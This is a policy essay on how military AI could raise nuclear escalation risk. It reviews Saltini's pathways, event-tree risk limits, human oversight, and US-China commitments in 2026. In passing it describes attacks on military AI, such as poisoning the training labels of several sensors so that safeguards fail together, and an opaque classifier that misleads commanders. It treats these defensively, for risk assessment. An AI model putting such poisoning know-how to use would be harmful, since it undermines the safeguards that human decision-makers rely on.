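The belief that hacking is safe could itself lead to escalation. Many players in the wargame chose the exploit because they considered it less escalatory than other options. An attacker who thinks this way may be quicker to break into a system whose nuclear role it doesn't know about. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives an example in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), where a state uses AI in a cyber attack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons,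 and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

### Collapse of conventional defences

The third pathway starts with an attack that disables an AI system that other forces depend on. For this to lead to nuclear escalation, the failure must spread through the network, and the forces must be unable to switch back to manual operation in time. The rival must then exploit the weakness, or seem about to. Finally, the leaders of the weakened state must decide that a limited nuclear strike is better than defeat.

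The final step, nuclear use by a state that fears conventional defeat, has a precedent in Cold War planning. Schneider notes that for much of the Cold War, the United States planned to use nuclear weapons in Europe because it expected Soviet conventional forces to overrun NATO. SIPRI says that a state that considers its conventional forces inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. According to Kunertova, Russia came to rely more on its shorter-range nuclear weapons after the war in Ukraine wore down its conventional forces, but it has not used one despite years of heavy losses. Kunertova also points out that decades of exercises give no assurance that a nuclear strike would stay limited, which gives leaders a strong reason to hold back.

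The spread of the failure is the step least likely to happen. Schneider explains that networks with many small nodes and several routes between them keep working after losing some nodes, while those built around a few large hubs can fail all at once. A week-long outage of a logistics planning system would be a nuisance, but to bring down a whole region's defences, an attacker would probably have to disable a hub and have an army ready to move before it was repaired.

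This pathway also applies rather poorly to Saltini's Western readers. NATO's strength lies largely in advanced conventional forces, so it would have to lose a great deal before nuclear use seemed like the only option left. A weaker state whose networks the West had attacked would reach that point sooner. Saltini does not discuss what Western cyber attacks might provoke.

The most direct objection to linking AI with nuclear escalation comes from Kunertova's study for the Atlantic Council. Policy experts and scholars considered an attack on the Baltic region by many AI-enabled drones, and ranked seven responses by how escalatory they seemed. They put diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, first, followed by conventional strikes, cyber attacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered economic sanctions slower. They thought a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics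 with an electromagnetic pulse was the least likely response and the most escalatory, and agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

Kunertova concludes that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, and that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. This conclusion rests on the judgement of experts considering NATO's choices, and an adversary might rank the responses differently.

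Even if the objection holds everywhere, it doesn't rule out the third pathway, because a collapsing front is an effect on the ground. It doesn't rule out the first either, since leaders can only act on what they believe is happening on the ground, and false data can change that belief. The attacker's version of the second pathway also remains possible, because there the attacker is acting on an opportunity. The objection mainly weakens the idea that a state would use nuclear weapons merely because someone had interfered with its AI.

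### Many narrow systems at once

Saltini's remaining pathway is the vaguest. She says that the "aggregate effects" of AI in conventional systems and intelligence platforms could be unpredictable in the nuclear domain, but she does not specify which systems would interact or how. For these effects to lead to escalation, at a minimum, one system's output would have to affect another, the errors would have to reinforce each other with nobody monitoring the systems as a whole, and the result would have to reach people who make nuclear decisions.

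Military software could contribute to escalation without being hacked, even if each program works roughly as its designers intended. In a hypothetical case, Country A's logistics software moves fuel forward early because it forecasts bad weather. Country B's surveillance model flags the movement as unusual, and B's decision-support system recommends a higher state of readiness. A's warning software then detects B's preparations.

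The chain will most likely break because separate mistakes often point to different conclusions, or because someone asks why the fuel moved. The mistakes are more likely to agree if the systems share data, a supplier or an underlying model. People may also have less chance to ask questions. SIPRI warns that military AI can shorten the time for decisions, and that an opaque recommendation can bias a commander towards acting. Kunertova adds that complex AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to tell apart from foreign interference. A government in a crisis might then treat its own software fault as an attack.

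This pathway doesn't require a cyber attack, so the research on cyber conflict cannot rule it out. Kunertova's finding doesn't rule it out either, because each side is misreading real activity on the ground, namely the fuel and the preparations. Better surveillance could interrupt this chain of events if people used it to check one system against another, but could lengthen the chain if they simply added one more automatic input.

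There is little direct evidence either way. Rautenbach writes that much of what people "know" about AI in nuclear decisions rests on theory and historical analogy, and calls for wargames that compare teams with and without AI support. Even with such wargames, the fourth pathway would be hard to test, because it is compatible with almost any combination of systems and failures. It is a reason to look for data and models shared across a military, but it gives no way to tell which combination to worry about.

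## How to measure the risk and limit it

In the commentary, Saltini responds to this uncertainty by urging Western states to write guidelines for military AI based on "metrics" of how a cyber weakness would affect the area where they use it. She also wants human oversight, the ability to return to manual control when something looks wrong, research on defences, and no AI in critical NC3 functions. The commentary does not define the metrics, so a defence ministry would have to look for them in her other work, which offers a list of risk factors from 2023, a numerical limit from 2024 and a general rule from 2025.

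### Classifying a system

Saltini divides the risk factors in her 2023 report into two groups. One group, technological risks, concerns the model itself: how well people can understand its reasoning, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how much it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. She includes confident errors, cyber vulnerability and misalignment under reliability.

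Integration risks depend on where a military uses the model and how closely people supervise it. Saltini distinguishes three levels of autonomy: light automation of one task, semi-autonomous systems that leave crucial decisions to people, and full autonomy. She also ranks uses in NC3 by their impact:

| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of equipment, choosing communication paths, training |
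| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting actions in a crisis, identifying prelaunch activity, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

The classifier that mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers is hard to rate. Its impact is moderate if the assessor looks only at what the model does, which is analyse sensor data. If the assessor looks at what staff officers do with its output, the impact is high, because launchers leaving their base could be prelaunch activity. Its autonomy is light if an analyst looks at every image. If analysts see only the images it flags, they will miss whatever it fails to flag, and "semi-autonomous" seems closer.

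Saltini gives no rule for settling such cases, but she says that an opaque, error-prone vision model would be high-risk in satellite image analysis, which suggests the stricter reading. That reading makes more sense for nuclear risk, because the harm comes from how people use the label. However, it would put much ordinary surveillance software in the high-risk category, at least during a crisis.

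The rating matters because Saltini wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to stop putting the most advanced models into the NC3 uses with the highest integration risks. This moratorium would last until the models were fully interpretable and their technological risks were solved. She left the scoring system for others to develop. Cyber vulnerability is one of three parts of reliability, which is one of five technological factors. If an assessor averaged the parts and then the factors, cyber vulnerability would make up one-fifteenth of the technological score, and a model that was easy to hack could still score well. For the danger the commentary describes, a minimum standard on each factor would work better than an average.

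In her 2025 brief, Saltini reduces the assessment to three variables: the technology's attributes, the scope of its role within or adjacent to NC3, and the level of human control and redundancy, meaning backups that can do the same job. Because the assessment covers adjacent systems, it includes the drone classifier even if its owners place it outside NC3. Because redundancy counts, the same model can be acceptable in one design and not in another. Saltini considers an unverified black-box vision model very risky in intelligence collection, but thinks a similar model could be beneficial if it had a backup and its cyber and hallucination risks were largely under control.

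Saltini adds the rule that a failure of AI "should never result in catastrophic consequences". This is a sensible design goal if it means that no single failure should be enough to cause a catastrophe. Later in the brief she makes the rule stricter, writing that an AI failure must not lead to miscalculation or increase the risk of catastrophe. Hardly any nuclear-adjacent system could meet that standard, since one wrong label can cause a staff officer to miscalculate. Testing also can't prove that a failure will never have these effects. Engineers can show that a failure is rare, but somebody then has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

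### A numerical limit

Saltini and Pan had suggested a number two months before the brief came out, using the regulation of civil nuclear power as their model. Early American rules specified which safety features reactor operators had to install. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study instead estimated how likely different chains of failures were, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded this kind of research after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation.

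Under a benchmark like this, the operator chooses the safeguards. In the commission's illustration, a skydiving regulator requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't say whether to use a rip cord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think this suits military AI because countries will use AI in different ways and the technology will change faster than any list of required safeguards.

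They propose that countries first agree on the general goal that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then set measurable limits. Their example is an accidental launch risk below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They do not explain how they chose this figure, which is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark.

The goal and the limit can also conflict. If AI reduced a country's annual risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, it would meet the goal, but the risk would still be over the limit. If AI raised the risk from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 20 million, it would miss the goal even though the risk stayed within the limit. A government would need to know its risk without AI to tell which situation it was in.

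### Working through an event tree

Saltini and Pan would check a system against the limit with an event tree, a diagram that follows one initial failure through each safeguard. Their example starts when an AI hallucinates threat data. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the source. If both safeguards fail, the false data shapes recommendations for a strike. Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so the ones below are invented.

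| Step | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| The AI produces a false report of a threat | 0.1 per year |
| A second sensor fails to correct it | 0.01 |
| The analyst misses the error | 0.1 |
| Leaders launch | 0.001 |

Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10,000,000 per year, which is exactly the limit. But Saltini and Pan apply the limit to all initial failures combined, so this design would leave no room for any other kind of error.

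Now suppose an attacker corrupts both sensors, perhaps by poisoning labels used to train each sensor's software. The second sensor now fails to correct the false report half the time, so the probability of that failure rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The result is 1 in 200,000 per year, fifty times the limit, even though nothing else in the table has changed.

The multiplication is still correct, but it would be wrong to use 0.01 when someone is deliberately making the sensors fail together, because that figure comes from tests in which they failed independently. Saltini and Pan list cyber attacks among AI's weaknesses, but their example starts with a hallucination, so it doesn't show this problem.

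A chance of about 2% that such an attack has occurred would double the total risk. Let q be the probability that an attacker has corrupted both sensors. The second sensor then fails with probability 0.01 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q, which doubles when q rises from zero to about 2%. Engineers can't estimate q from test records, because it depends on an adversary's skill and intentions. An attack timed for a stand-off would probably raise the last two figures as well.

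The last figure is the hardest to defend. If n false warnings reach leaders and none leads to a launch, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a launch per false warning is below about 3/n. Justifying 0.001 would take about 3,000 such warnings, and nobody has that much data. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods are weak at assessing human and organisational factors, and note that this is why the American regulator still requires layers of backup systems.

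The tree also ends too early to cover much of what Saltini fears in the commentary. In the false-launcher example, the dangerous decision was to raise the alert level, which the rival then noticed. Counting only accidental launches would leave out this route to nuclear use. If leaders raised the alert level in response to one in ten of the reports that reach them, the original sensor figures would give one mistaken alert per 100,000 years. The total risk would stay below the limit only if fewer than 1 in 100 of those alerts ended in nuclear use.

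Saltini and Pan accept that countries may find they cannot measure the risk with confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. That seems right, but the best use of an event tree is probably to compare designs. In the attack above, halving the analyst's error rate would halve the risk, while keeping the second sensor independent would cut it by a factor of fifty. This comparison holds even if the other figures are badly wrong.

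A numerical limit would be harder to turn into an international agreement than a promise of human control. Saltini and Pan point out that other countries can't easily verify such a promise. But to prove that it met a numerical limit, a state would have to show its rivals how often its warning systems fail.

### Human oversight and manual control

The commentary stresses human oversight. Nine months later, Saltini and Pan wrote that unless states keep the risk below a numerical limit, commitments to a human in the loop provide "little more than an illusion of safety". They object to treating a person's presence as proof that a system is safe. But the analyst is still one of the safeguards in the tree, and removing the analyst from the example would make the risk ten times higher.

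Their article departs further from Saltini's earlier position on bans. It criticises rules that exclude certain types of frontier AI because they do not guarantee a low enough risk. Saltini had proposed a moratorium on advanced models in 2023, and in the commentary she ruled out AI in critical NC3 functions. The big advantage of a ban over a numerical limit is that a government can apply it without estimating anything. Since the estimates are so uncertain, it makes sense to keep the ban for the few most critical functions and use event trees for the many systems around them.

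Returning to manual control works best when an attack shuts a system down, because the failure is obvious. A logistics officer may then have days to arrange deliveries by phone, but still has to know how. Saltini's 2023 report lists continuing to operate without AI in extreme situations among France's measures for keeping its forces resilient. Such a plan needs regular practice. Bianco and Paul (2024) warn in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, a European Leadership Network report, that heavy reliance on new technology can erode people's judgement and leave them without the skills to cope when it fails.

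A poisoned classifier is a harder case. Saltini wants people to be able to take over "should anomalies arise", but they may never notice one. Bianco and Paul add that undertrained personnel may ignore signs of a hack. As a partial solution, analysts could examine a random sample of raw images without seeing the AI's labels. This would maintain their skills and might catch an error before a crisis. Automatically switching to manual control at the first odd reading would be less wise, because an attacker could then disable a working system by making it look faulty.

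People also need time to do the work by hand, and a warning of missiles in flight leaves only minutes. If checking the images takes forty minutes and leaders have ten, they must decide before the check is finished. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, includes one panelist's argument that delay itself can help calm a crisis. A government that uses AI to shorten its response time may therefore lose both the chance to check by hand and the calming effect of waiting.

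### Tests and checklists

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the US government, proposes tests that could supply some of the missing figures. It recommends measuring how often a model confidently produces false content, using data that resemble its real task. Testers would also watch operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the AI to see how the model and its operators behave. Watching the operators could replace the invented 0.1 for the analyst with a measurement. The simulated attacks could show whether one attack defeats several safeguards at once, information the event tree requires.

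The memo covers NC3 and the upkeep of nuclear warheads, so an agency could follow it in full without ever testing the drone classifier. The roundtable participants also considered intelligence and surveillance, and they agreed that the risks of AI-enabled surveillance can feasibly be reduced without making it less useful. This is more optimistic than Saltini's rating of prelaunch detection as high-impact, but the two views are compatible because a high-impact system can still have good safeguards.

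Bianco and Paul offer guardrails and a checklist of open-ended questions instead of tests. They consider AI together with five other technologies, including cyber operations and deepfakes, because their combined effects may be worse than their separate ones. This approach comes closest to addressing the concern in the commentary about many narrow systems interacting. A state can use the checklist immediately, without negotiating with anyone, and Bianco and Paul intend it partly for governments that are reluctant to adopt the guardrails. But open-ended questions do not produce a limit, and a government that audits itself can easily give comfortable answers.

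### What governments have adopted

Most commitments, like the American and Chinese statement of November 2024, concern the decision to use nuclear weapons or the nuclear command system itself. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 includes a policy of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into NC3. None of these clearly covers a surveillance model outside NC3. The *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI comes nearer, because it closely follows the wording of the 2022 French, British and American promise, which also covers actions that inform nuclear decisions. The *Blueprint* is not binding, and Saltini reports that the United States, the United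 Kingdom, France and Pakistan supported it while China did not. She urged the European Union to raise AI at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members had held no significant discussion of AI and nuclear weapons by early 2025.

The United States and China went further in 2026, at least in words. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). By mid-November the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an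 alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

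The November understanding is broad enough to include nuclear-adjacent systems, but it would probably help little in the false-launcher example, where people already make every important decision. The alert channel could help more if a country raised its alert level, discovered that its classifier was wrong, and told its rival why it had done so. The country would have to notice the error first, and then admit that its surveillance had failed.
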